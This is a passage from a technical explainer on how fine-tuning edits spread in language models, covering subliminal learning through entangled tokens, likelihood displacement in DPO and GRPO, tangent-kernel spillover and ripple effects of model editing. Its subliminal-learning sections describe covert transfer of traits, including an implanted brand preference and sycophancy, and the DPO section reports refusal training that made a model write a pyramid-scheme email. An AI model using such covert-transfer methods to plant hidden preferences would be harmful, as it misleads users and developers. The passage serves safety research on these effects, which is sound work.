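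The other rows don't have this problem because they leave the word's vector unchanged. Masking the word's 5, 20 and 100 closest neighbors during training cut its probability from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, respectively. Masking equally many random tokens of similar frequency left it at 0.49, so the drop does not come from masking too much of the training signal. In principle, the student could still have recovered the shift Δ*h* from the tens of thousands of remaining tokens. It did not, presumably because training gives little weight to low-probability tokens. This comparison comes from a single run.

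The last two rows show that the neighbors are also enough to produce some transfer. Here the student had no fine-tuned teacher, so the masked word could not have come from some other trace of a teacher's training. The student learned to match the original model's probabilities, with some extra probability added to the neighbors. The masked word's probability rose to 0.07 when the extra probability was 0.2, and to 0.13 when it was 0.4. Both are still far below the 0.51 that a real teacher produced.

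Madl also replaced the masked word's vector after training. That vector had played no part in the student's loss, so Madl could train one student and test it with different vectors. Vectors that did not overlap with the neighbors gave a probability of zero. Across 27 vectors, the rise in logit had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the amount of overlap, which Madl had calculated in advance. Because this measure compares logits before and after training, a low starting score can't explain the result.

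### Orthogonalization as a remedy

The same edit can prevent the transfer. When Madl orthogonalized the word's vector before distillation, the masked word's probability stayed near its original value, and the model's other predictions were as good as before. The student could still learn the word from examples that contained it.

However, orthogonalization requires the developer to know which word to protect. Madl also tried to make all the unembedding vectors overlap less, but this wrecked the model's predictions on ordinary text before it reduced the transfer. Orthogonalization can also block spread that the developer wants. If the vector for "large" no longer overlaps with the vector for "big", training on "big" will do less to teach the model about "large".

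### Brand names, and students built from other models

The effect extends beyond numbers and animals to brand names. Madl repeated the experiment with ten single-token brand names, and their probability rose to 0.40 on average, with a range of 0.09 to 0.75. In one test, the student named the brand in every text it wrote in response to 28 neutral prompts, while the original model never did. Orthogonalization again removed the effect. For names of several tokens, only the first token became more likely, not the complete name.

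The teacher and student don't need to start from the same model either. Madl compared Pythia-410M with a version that its developers had trained separately on data without duplicates. For each word, Madl listed the 40 closest neighbors in each model and calculated the Jaccard index, which is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average was 0.66, or about 32 shared neighbors out of 40, compared with 0.00 for random tokens. Lee and colleagues also found that neighborhoods are similar in separately trained models. Because of this similarity, a masked word can pass from one model to another.

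In one test the student was RedPajama-3B, which splits text into the same tokens as Pythia but differs in size and training data. The masked word reached an average probability of 0.58, compared with 0.53 when the student was a copy of the teacher's original model. By contrast, the number-sequence experiments mostly fail unless teacher and student share a starting point.

### Where the neighbor effect is weak

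Random tokens are an unusual training text, and the effect was weaker when Madl used natural text with the chosen word deleted. The word's probability rose by 0.15, compared with 0.49 on random tokens. Storing the student's weights in a common 16-bit format during training also reduced the transfer, from 0.51 to 0.04 in Pythia, but the mixed-precision methods that developers often use did not.

The effect was weaker still on number sequences. Madl made a teacher model favor one digit and trained student models on the number sequences it wrote, with that digit masked. The digit's probability rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017. Orthogonalization reduced it to zero, so overlapping vectors contribute in this setting, though Madl does not claim they are the main cause.

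Behavior that depends on the situation does not seem to spread through neighboring words. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with users' false claims, then masked words such as "yes", "no" and "right" when training the student. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Masking the neighbors of those words too reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step had nearly eliminated the transfer of a single word. Swapping parts between the trained and original models showed that the behavior came from the layers that compute the hidden state.

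Madl is the study's only author, and most of the causal tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters. The tests are strong evidence that a model can learn a single masked token through its neighbors, but much weaker evidence about how a student model acquires a preference for owls from a list of numbers.

### Other explanations for subliminal learning

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, raise two objections to token entanglement as an explanation for the number experiments. First, they cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which traits still transferred after the researchers excluded entangled tokens from the training data. Second, a student that has learned to prefer cats never answers "cat" when asked for its least favorite animal. If training had simply raised the logit of "cat", that answer should have become more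 likely too.

Their own explanation is that the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's hidden states in a nearly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model produced the preference for cats. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half the effect. When they removed the corresponding direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost no preference. These are also causal tests, and they address the number experiments more directly than Madl's do.

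Madl argues that the two accounts describe one mechanism, in which the student learns a shift of the hidden state and the overlapping output vectors turn it into a higher score for the masked word. This is convincing for masked words, since a single shift explained almost all the changes in logits. It's less convincing for preferences that produce different answers to different questions, because the later layers must then do more than pass a fixed shift to the output. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) further complicates Madl's account, because students imitated a steering vector when the researchers had steered the teacher with one, but not when they had instructed the teacher.

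Subliminal learning also depends on the training method and on matching prompts. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, one student named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, and 1% of the time with another. They also varied the rank of LoRA, which sets the size of the matrices it adds. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, peaking at 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in that case. Madl trained all the parameters too, but those students still learned the masked word, which is another sign that the masked-word effect and the number effect have at least partly different causes.

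Subliminal learning is probably not just an artifact of LoRA, though. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained a set of number sequences. With data from a Qwen teacher, 18 of 20 searches produced an instruction that named the right animal. The method also worked on data from which the student had learned nothing, so the data contained the information even when ordinary training failed to pick it up. Two Llama models barely acquired the preference with LoRA but did acquire it when the researchers trained only their input embeddings. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences transferred in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested.

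A trait passed from teacher to student often spreads to related traits. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for 30 different colors, animals or cities and measured how training changed the student's probability for every option in the group. In 75% of cases, another option, often a similar one, gained more than the teacher's favorite. When the favorite was emerald, for example, the student's probability could increase more for "green" than for "emerald". When it was vermilion, the average gain in log probability corresponded to a factor of about 54,000 for "red" but only 1.2 for "vermilion".

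Zhao and Zhong then checked which measurements predict this spread. Three measures based on entangled tokens had correlations with it between −0.13 and 0.44, depending on the measure and the setting. They also took the shift that an instruction caused in the teacher's hidden states and added it to an untrained student. The effect on the student predicted the spread better, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.81. These are only correlations, but they suggest that the neighbors of a preference are easier to find among directions in the hidden states than among individual tokens.

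## How training a preference for "No" over "Never" can raise "Yes"

Each step of preference training pushes the probability of one answer up and another down. If the two answers have similar vectors, the pushes largely cancel, and what remains can raise the probability of an answer the developer never wanted.

### A loss that depends only on the gap

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), now a common form of preference training. Let *p*₊ and *p*₋ be the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and let *r* be the ratio *p*₊/*p*₋ before training. DPO minimizes

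−log σ(β[log(*p*₊/*p*₋) − log *r*])

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point.

This loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose *p*₊ drops from 0.5 to 0.1 while *p*₋ drops from 0.1 to 0.001. The ratio rises from 5 to 100, so the loss falls, even though the preferred answer is only a fifth as likely as before. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to losses that specify only the difference between the two answers.

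*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi et al., 2024) named this result likelihood displacement. The average log probability of the preferred answers falls even though training reduces the loss, and the lost probability has to go to other answers. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

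### What remains when two similar vectors cancel

The simplest case has answers of one token each. The gradient of log *p*₊ with respect to the hidden state is again *u*₊ − *m*, where *m* is the weighted average of the unembedding vectors. DPO raises log *p*₊ and lowers log *p*₋, so the average drops out:

Δ*h* = η[(*u*₊ − *m*) − (*u*₋ − *m*)] = η(*u*₊ − *u*₋)

By the logit-change rule, the logit of any token *z* then changes by η*u*_z · (*u*₊ − *u*₋).

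Let "No" be (1, 0), "Never" (0.8, −0.6) and "Yes" (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1. The cosine similarity is 0.8 between "No" and "Never" and 0.6 between "No" and "Yes", since opposites also share many contexts. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along

(1, 0) − (0.8, −0.6) = (0.2, 0.6)

"No" and "Never" both lie mostly along the first axis, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancels that component. The difference points mainly along the second axis, as does "Yes". With η = 1, each step raises the logit of "No" by 0.2, lowers that of "Never" by 0.2 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.6. The table starts from a hidden state of (4, 1).

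| | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 4 |
| After 1 step | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 6 |
| After 5 steps | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 30 |

The ratio improves at every step, yet the model ends up answering "Yes".

The same vectors can also produce benign displacement. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Yes" moves the hidden state along (0.4, −0.8), which favors "Never". After five steps, the probability of "No" has fallen to 0.35 and that of "Never" has risen to 0.64, so the answer is still negative.

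The example keeps the unembedding vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues also let them change, and found that the rate of change of log *p*₊ is proportional to

(*u*₊ − *m*) · (*u*₊ − *u*₋) + (1 − *p*₊ + *p*₋)‖*h*‖²

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the hidden state. The first term comes from moving the hidden state and can be negative. The second comes from changing the token vectors and is never negative. A preferred token can therefore lose probability only if training moves the hidden state.

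In the example, if both parts trained at the same rate, the second term would easily outweigh the first, because it starts at about 9.4, compared with −0.05 for the first. In a real model, all the parameters in the blocks help move the hidden state, which presumably gives the first term much more weight. The theory treats each hidden state as a freely adjustable vector, so we can't use it to calculate the balance between the two terms in a particular network.

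### Training on a single prompt

Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity or to interactions among many training examples. Razin and colleagues therefore trained on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers. For each prompt, the model had to answer whether it would make a given statement. They first fine-tuned the models briefly in the ordinary way on such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single one.

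The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two points in training, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred word's probability | Notable gains by words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
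| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These experiments show that displacement can occur without a large dataset or a small model. Words with opposite meanings appeared only when the preferred and rejected words were similar, as the geometry suggests.

The catastrophic cases look less dramatic in the detailed results. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after 5 steps of training "No" over "Never", and it was among the top gainers in all eight stable runs. By step 25, however, most of the probability had moved back to a variant of "no", a separate token with a space before the word. In Gemma, affirmative words were among the top three gainers in only a few of ten runs. In four of the six rows, the preferred word had a higher probability at the end of training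 than at the start, so its fall was temporary.

Razin and colleagues also measured how much of *u*₊ − *u*₋ points along the preferred word's vector. In every pair, the part perpendicular to that vector was larger than the part along it. For "No" and "Never", the parallel part had length 1.62 and the perpendicular part 2.26 in OLMo, compared with 0.16 and 3.14 in Gemma. A large perpendicular part allows unrelated or opposite words to gain, but it does not determine which words do. Gemma had a far more lopsided split, yet "Yes" rose much more consistently in OLMo.

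### A similarity score for longer answers

When answers are many tokens long, the edit can spread in a second way. Raising a token's probability at one position changes its unembedding vector by a multiple of the hidden state there. This changes the token's score at every position with a similar hidden state. If the rejected and preferred answers have similar hidden states, lowering the rejected answer's probability tends to lower the preferred answer's too.

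Razin and colleagues turned this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and call the sum *H*₊. Do the same for the rejected answer to get *H*₋. Then

CHES = *H*₊ · *H*₋ − ‖*H*₊‖²

A higher score means the rejected answer overlaps more with the preferred answer, relative to the preferred answer's overlap with itself. The exact theory multiplies each pair of hidden states by its own coefficient, which can be negative. The score sets all the coefficients to one. This is a rough simplification, since only about 69% of them were positive in practice.

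To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in two public preference datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more log probability its preferred answers lost, without exception, and preferred answers in low-scoring groups gained log probability. Two other measures did not predict displacement: the edit distance between the two answers, which counts the changes needed to turn one into the other, and the dot product of their final hidden states.

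Length accounts for part of this ranking. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would score 20,000 − 10,000 = 10,000. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 20,000 − 40,000 = −20,000. Real hidden states differ, but over 99% of their dot products were positive in Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, and high-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. A normalized version of the score uses average hidden states instead of sums, which removes most of this bias.

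### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

A safety experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how much displacement can matter. They wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench collection. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a separate model that scores answers chose the preferred one.

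DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on unseen test prompts were similar. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were refusals with nearly the same wording, but after training on that pair, it wrote the email.

Over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, like "No" and "Never". When the researchers trained only on these pairs, refusal rates still dropped. Refusal rates also dropped after training on pairs of two compliant answers, but that is less surprising because the preferred answer was itself harmful.

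The researchers then compared three ways to prevent the drop in refusals. The first was to train only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized CHES scores, which mostly contained one refusal and one compliant answer. The second was to add a supervised term, −λ log *p*₊, to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred answer's probability, with λ setting the term's weight. The third was to train on human-labeled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. All three prevented the drop, and filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more than adding the supervised term did.

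The log probabilities of the preferred answers complicate the explanation.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with the supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering reduced displacement, but the preferred refusals still lost a lot of probability, which evidently went to other refusals rather than to harmful answers. This makes sense if the difference between a refusal and a compliant answer points toward refusing in general. The supervised term stopped the displacement but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did, so a developer who tracks only the preferred answer's probability could choose the less effective method.

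The filtered set was also tiny, since 5% of the roughly 370 training prompts is about 18 pairs. Filtering worked with up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more. They did not compare the filtered set with a random 5%, so part of the benefit may come from training less.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, tracked many possible answers during DPO and found that all of them became less likely, including ones similar to the preferred answer. They proposed a different explanation, the squeezing effect, which arises when training lowers the probability of a token that is already unlikely.

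The effect appears even if each logit can change independently. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01, and a gradient step with η = 1 lowers the last one. The first logit rises by 0.90 and the second by only 0.05, following the proportional rule for independent logits. The probabilities become 0.958, 0.023, 0.018 and 0.002. The second token loses about half its probability even though its logit rose, because the first token's logit rose much more. If the same step lowers the first token instead, the probabilities become 0.886, 0.057, 0.045 and 0.011, so the other three tokens all gain.

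This matters because many preference datasets contain answers written by people or other models (off-policy data), which the model would rarely write itself. Answers sampled from the model (on-policy data) tend to be more probable, so lowering their probability should cause less squeezing. To reduce the squeezing, Ren and Sutherland first train the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are less unlikely when DPO lowers their probability.

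*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measured the effects of standard DPO on Pythia-410M. The log probability of preferred answers fell by 11.90 and that of rejected answers fell by 26.35. The log probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85, which multiplies its probability by about 350.

However, Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing alone cannot explain displacement. In the one-token setting with a fixed hidden state, DPO pushes the preferred token up as well as the dispreferred token down, and the effects on all other tokens' logits cancel. Only the logits of the preferred and dispreferred tokens change, so the preferred token cannot lose probability. With longer answers, the cancellation should be incomplete because the model predicts most of the tokens in different contexts, so squeezing may contribute. It is still unlikely to be the whole cause, since the models in the refusal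 experiment had written their own training answers.

Some later work, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), treats "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" as two names for the same thing. It is clearer to use "displacement" for the preferred answer's fall in likelihood and "squeezing" for one possible cause.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

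Displacement also occurs outside DPO. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

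The researchers took math questions for which a model's eight answers included both right and wrong ones. For each question, they reset the model, applied a single GRPO update and measured how the log probability of the correct answers changed. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this log probability fell for a significant share of the questions. In two Qwen models, it often rose only slightly. When the researchers removed the downward push on wrong answers, many of the smallest gains became several times larger. This is causal evidence that the push had limited how much the probability of correct answers rose.

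The worst-affected questions had wrong answers that were nearly right, or that reached the right result in the wrong format. Such answers share most of their reasoning with the correct ones, so under the theory, similar hidden states probably explain the effect here too. But removing the downward push on wrong answers altogether lowered one model's average performance by 1.3%, so the push is also useful. Deng and colleagues instead weakened it for the tokens in wrong answers that most affect the correct ones. This improved math results in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

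*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. Its theorem includes both explanations, with a wrong answer doing more damage when the model assigns it low probability and when the hidden states for that answer resemble those for a correct one. *SPS* (2026) adds a problem that matters mainly in reinforcement learning. As probability concentrates on the answers that are already most likely, the model tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to find a better line of reasoning.

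### Attempts to fix it

Many of the newer remedies weaken the downward push on the rejected answer. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reduces it when that answer is already very unlikely, and *MaPPO* (2025) softens it using prior knowledge about the answers. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds a similar problem in models that process images and text, where rejected answers that the model already distinguishes from good ones still produce large, noisy gradients.

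Other remedies change the training objective or the optimization method. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues replace the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The sharpness-aware method looks for parameters that can change slightly without greatly increasing the loss.

These methods mainly address the size of the push, not necessarily its direction. In the geometric account, the direction determines whether the lost probability goes to another refusal or to a harmful answer. Filtering changes the direction by choosing different pairs, but it discards most of the data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which still describes displacement as a critical issue, proposes a compromise that keeps pairs of similar answers but uses them only as noisy evidence about which changes to the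 model are improvements. It doesn't train directly on the gap between the two answers.

Most of the theory considers one preference pair at a time, but real training combines thousands. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO also raises the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one. The update from one pair therefore affects related answers in other pairs, and the paper suggests that this interference can itself lower the probability of preferred answers.

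## Why changing one answer changes answers to other prompts

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step that changes its answer to one prompt usually changes its answers to others. The logit-change rule describes how an edit spreads between tokens at one position. A similar rule, with gradients in place of unembedding vectors, describes how it spreads between prompts.

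### The first-order rule

Let *f*(*x*) be one output of the model for prompt *x*, such as the logit of a particular token. Its gradient *g*(*x*) lists how fast *f*(*x*) changes with each parameter. If training changes the parameters by a small amount Δθ, the output for another prompt *x′* changes by about

*g*(*x′*) · Δθ

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the parameters. To raise *f*(*x*), a training step moves the parameters along its gradient, so Δθ = η*g*(*x*). Therefore:

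change in *f*(*x′*) ≈ η *g*(*x′*) · *g*(*x*)

The tangent kernel is the dot product of two gradients, those of the model's outputs for *x* and *x′* with respect to its parameters. When it is positive, a small gradient step that raises the output for *x* also raises the output for *x′*, and when it is zero, the step has no first-order effect on the output for *x′*.

A model with two parameters, *a* and *b*, shows how this works. It takes a number *x* and outputs *f*(*x*) = *a* + *bx*. Raising *a* by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising *b* by 1 raises it by *x*, so the gradient is (1, *x*). Both parameters start at zero, and an editor wants to raise *f*(1) by 1. The gradient at *x* = 1 is (1, 1), whose dot product with itself is 2, so a step with η = 0.5 raises *f*(1) by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and moves the parameters to (0.5, 0.5).

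| Input | Distance from 1 | Gradient | Kernel with input 1 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4 | (1, −3) | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 (edited) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 |

The inputs −1 and 3 are equally far from 1, yet the edit does not change *f*(−1) and changes *f*(3) twice as much as *f*(1). The editor could keep *f*(3) unchanged by moving the parameters to (1.5, −0.5) instead, but then *f*(−1) would rise by 2. A large model has many more parameters that could be adjusted to offset such side effects, but ordinary training on the edited example does not optimize for this.

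### From one output to a whole vocabulary

A language model has one logit per token, so the kernel for two prompts is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* writes the effect of one training step on the log probabilities at *x′* as a product of three terms:

change in log *p*(*x′*) ≈ η *A*(*x′*) *K*(*x′*, *x*) [*e*ᵧ − *p*(*x*)]

The bracket on the right is the gap between the training target and the model's prediction, which is positive for the correct token *y* and negative for all the others. The kernel *K* converts this gap into logit changes at *x′*. *A* subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities at *x′*, because raising every logit equally would not change any probability. The gap is close to zero when the model already predicts the correct token with near certainty, so training on such an example barely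 affects other prompts.

An experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the rule. One training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to read that image as "4". It also made the network more likely to read a 9 as "4", but hardly changed its reading of a 0. The ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed fairly stable for most of training, so these effects could build up over many steps. They faded as training converged. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a similar process could explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes uses a fact from the answer to one question when it answers another.

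### What the last layer contributes

The CHES score reflects the last layer's contribution to the kernel. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to its unembedding vector is the hidden state *h*(*x*), so for the same token at two prompts, this layer contributes the dot product of the two hidden states. For two different tokens it contributes zero, because each token has its own unembedding vector.

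Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the full kernel as

*K*(*x′*, *x*) = [*h*(*x′*) · *h*(*x*)] *I* + *W* *J*(*x′*) *J*(*x*)ᵀ *W*ᵀ

*I* is the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. *W* contains all the unembedding vectors, and *J*(*x*) describes how the hidden state at *x* changes with the parameters below the last layer. Because *W* appears in the second term, that term can also spread an edit from one token to another, so a step that raises the score of "large" at one prompt can raise the score of "big" at a different one.

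The last-layer term spreads a trained answer to other prompts largely regardless of their content. Tomihari proves that if all hidden states have nonnegative dot products with each other, this term favors the trained token over every other token at every prompt. The assumption is realistic, because the measured cosine similarities between hidden states from different samples were all positive. They averaged 0.61 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model (minimum 0.25) and 0.66 in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (minimum 0.04). If two hidden states have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.6, the last-layer term raises the trained token's logit 60% as much at the other prompt as at the trained one. The second term, which covers most of a large model's parameters, can add to this effect or offset it.

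### When the rule holds for a whole training run

The rule describes one small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients can change along the way. If they change little, which researchers call lazy training, the rule also describes the combined effect of all the steps. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved this way when the tasks were phrased as filling in a missing word.

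Fine-tuning is not always lazy, meaning that the model does not always stay close to its straight-line approximation around the original parameters. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) made lazy training more likely by penalizing the squared distance between the current and original parameters. For squared loss, they proved a limit on how far the model's outputs can drift from those of the approximation. A very strong penalty can keep the model too close to its starting point to learn the task well.

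Developers also use such penalties to try to limit side effects. But a penalty that makes the first-order rule more accurate does not shrink the tangent kernel.

### A lower limit on spillover

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove that under certain conditions, fine-tuning on a few examples must change a model's outputs elsewhere. Their proof considers every direction in parameter space that is a combination of the fine-tuning examples' gradients. Together these directions form the fine-tuning tangent space. For a direction *v* of length 1, the average of (*g*(*x′*) · *v*)² over a set of evaluation inputs measures how strongly a move along *v* changes the outputs for those inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ comes from the direction with the smallest effect:

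γ² = smallest average of (*g*(*x′*) · *v*)² over all *v* in the tangent space

Let *R* be the size of the change that the editor requires on the fine-tuning examples, and let σ be the largest change in those outputs that one unit of parameter movement can produce. Then, for some constant *c*:

average of ½[*f*(*x′*) after − *f*(*x′*) before]² ≥ *c*(γ*R*/σ)²

In words, the larger the edit and the greater the overlap, the more the evaluation outputs must change.

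The proof is short for a model that is linear in its parameters. Changing the fine-tuned outputs by *R* requires moving the parameters by at least *R*/σ. Gradient descent keeps this movement inside the tangent space, where each unit of movement changes the evaluation outputs by a root mean square of at least γ. The evaluation outputs therefore change by at least γ*R*/σ. Most of the full proof shows that in a nonlinear model, the gradients change too little during lazy training to cancel this effect.

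In the two-parameter example, the tangent space has one direction, (1, 1), *R* is 1, and σ is √2. If the only evaluation input is 3, γ is 4/√2, so γ*R*/σ is 2, which matches the change in the table. If it is −1, γ and γ*R*/σ are both zero.

The same example shows why small parameter changes do not remove the spillover. Halving the parameter change halves the change in *f*(3), but it also makes only half the edit. If the model were *f*(*x*) = 10*a* + 10*bx*, the same edit would need only a tenth of the parameter change, yet *f*(3) would still rise by 2. A developer therefore cannot conclude from a small parameter change that other answers stayed the same.

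The theorem assumes squared loss, while language models usually train with cross-entropy. It also requires lazy training and a small number of fine-tuning examples, and the bound weakens as that number grows, because γ depends on the single least harmful direction. If the editor in the example fine-tuned on two different inputs, the tangent space would cover the whole plane, including a direction that leaves *f*(3) unchanged. The bound would then drop to zero, even though the edit might still change *f*(3) a great deal, so a low overlap doesn't guarantee that other outputs stay the same. The formula also counts every change on the evaluation inputs, so it measures spillover only if the editor wanted those outputs to stay the same.

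### Distance between inputs is a poor guide

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models, two-layer networks and a small model with one attention layer. They trained each model on two populations of artificial inputs, A and B. Then they changed the target outputs for a few inputs from A, fine-tuned each model on only those examples, and measured how much the outputs for B changed.

In one set of tests, the inputs in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many directions the two subspaces shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B in the linear model rose 60-fold, from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.156 with all six shared. In the attention model, it rose from 0.006 to 0.149. Both populations are centered on zero, so the average squared distance between an input from A and one from B is the same in all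 these tests and cannot explain the increases.

In another set, A and B had the same center, but the researchers made B progressively wider. The spillover grew as B's inputs moved farther from A's, although one would expect it to shrink if edits mainly affected nearby inputs. However, the more distant inputs were also larger. In a linear model the gradient is the input itself, so the outputs for larger inputs change more for that reason alone. This test shows that spillover can reach distant inputs, but it does not separate the effect of distance from that of gradient size.

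As the theory predicts, penalizing parameter movement in the attention model substantially reduced how far the parameters moved, but populations with large overlap still had large spillover.

None of these models processes language, and Awasthi and colleagues say more detailed experiments are needed to confirm the explanation in large language models. Their result also concerns distance between raw inputs. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that distance between hidden states in language models can help predict how far bad behavior from narrow training will spread.

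### Comparing the gradients of two facts

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, applied gradient similarity to facts in language models. If *x* is a fact with question *q*ₓ and answer *a*ₓ, and *y* is a related fact, their measure is

GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇P(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), ∇P(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

P is the probability that the model gives to the answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. GradSim is the tangent kernel for two answers divided by the product of their gradients' lengths. It measures whether the two answers depend on the parameters in a similar way, but not how strongly. In the two-parameter example, the gradients at 1 and 3 have a cosine similarity of only 0.89, yet editing the output at 1 changes the output at 3 even more.

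The researchers took edits and related questions from RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, and mostly used its facts about well-known subjects. They edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with two methods, ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite parameters in selected layers. For each related question, they measured how many of 50 sampled answers contained the correct new answer. They also measured how much that answer's log probability rose, in absolute terms and relative to the rise for the edited fact.

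An edit to one fact propagated better to another when the two facts had a higher GradSim before the edit, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The data points formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the relationship within each cluster is weak, so 0.85 may overstate how well GradSim predicts the size of an individual effect.

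### "Not a citizen of Syria", and two other failures

Qin and colleagues illustrate three failures with an edit that changes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

After the edit, both models complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Across many edits, the new answer's log probability after the negated statement rose almost linearly with its log probability after the plain statement. The two prompts had very similar gradients, so the first-order rule predicts that an edit to one will carry over to the other. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) later found the same failure in both directions. The models still tended to give the edited answer when the edit was a plain statement and the test question its negation, and when the edit was negated and the question was not.

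The second failure, which Qin and colleagues call over-ripple, appears when someone asks which language DiCaprio speaks. The answer should change from English to Arabic, but the model outputs "Syria". "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than "Arabic" did. In ordinary fine-tuning, the last-layer term could produce this error because it raises the trained token's score at any prompt with a similar hidden state. But ROME and MEMIT do not change the unembedding vectors, so in these experiments the error must arise in earlier layers. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,489 edits that tests for such errors. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes one example, in which an edit changes the name of Microsoft's founder and the model is then asked when the company was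 founded.

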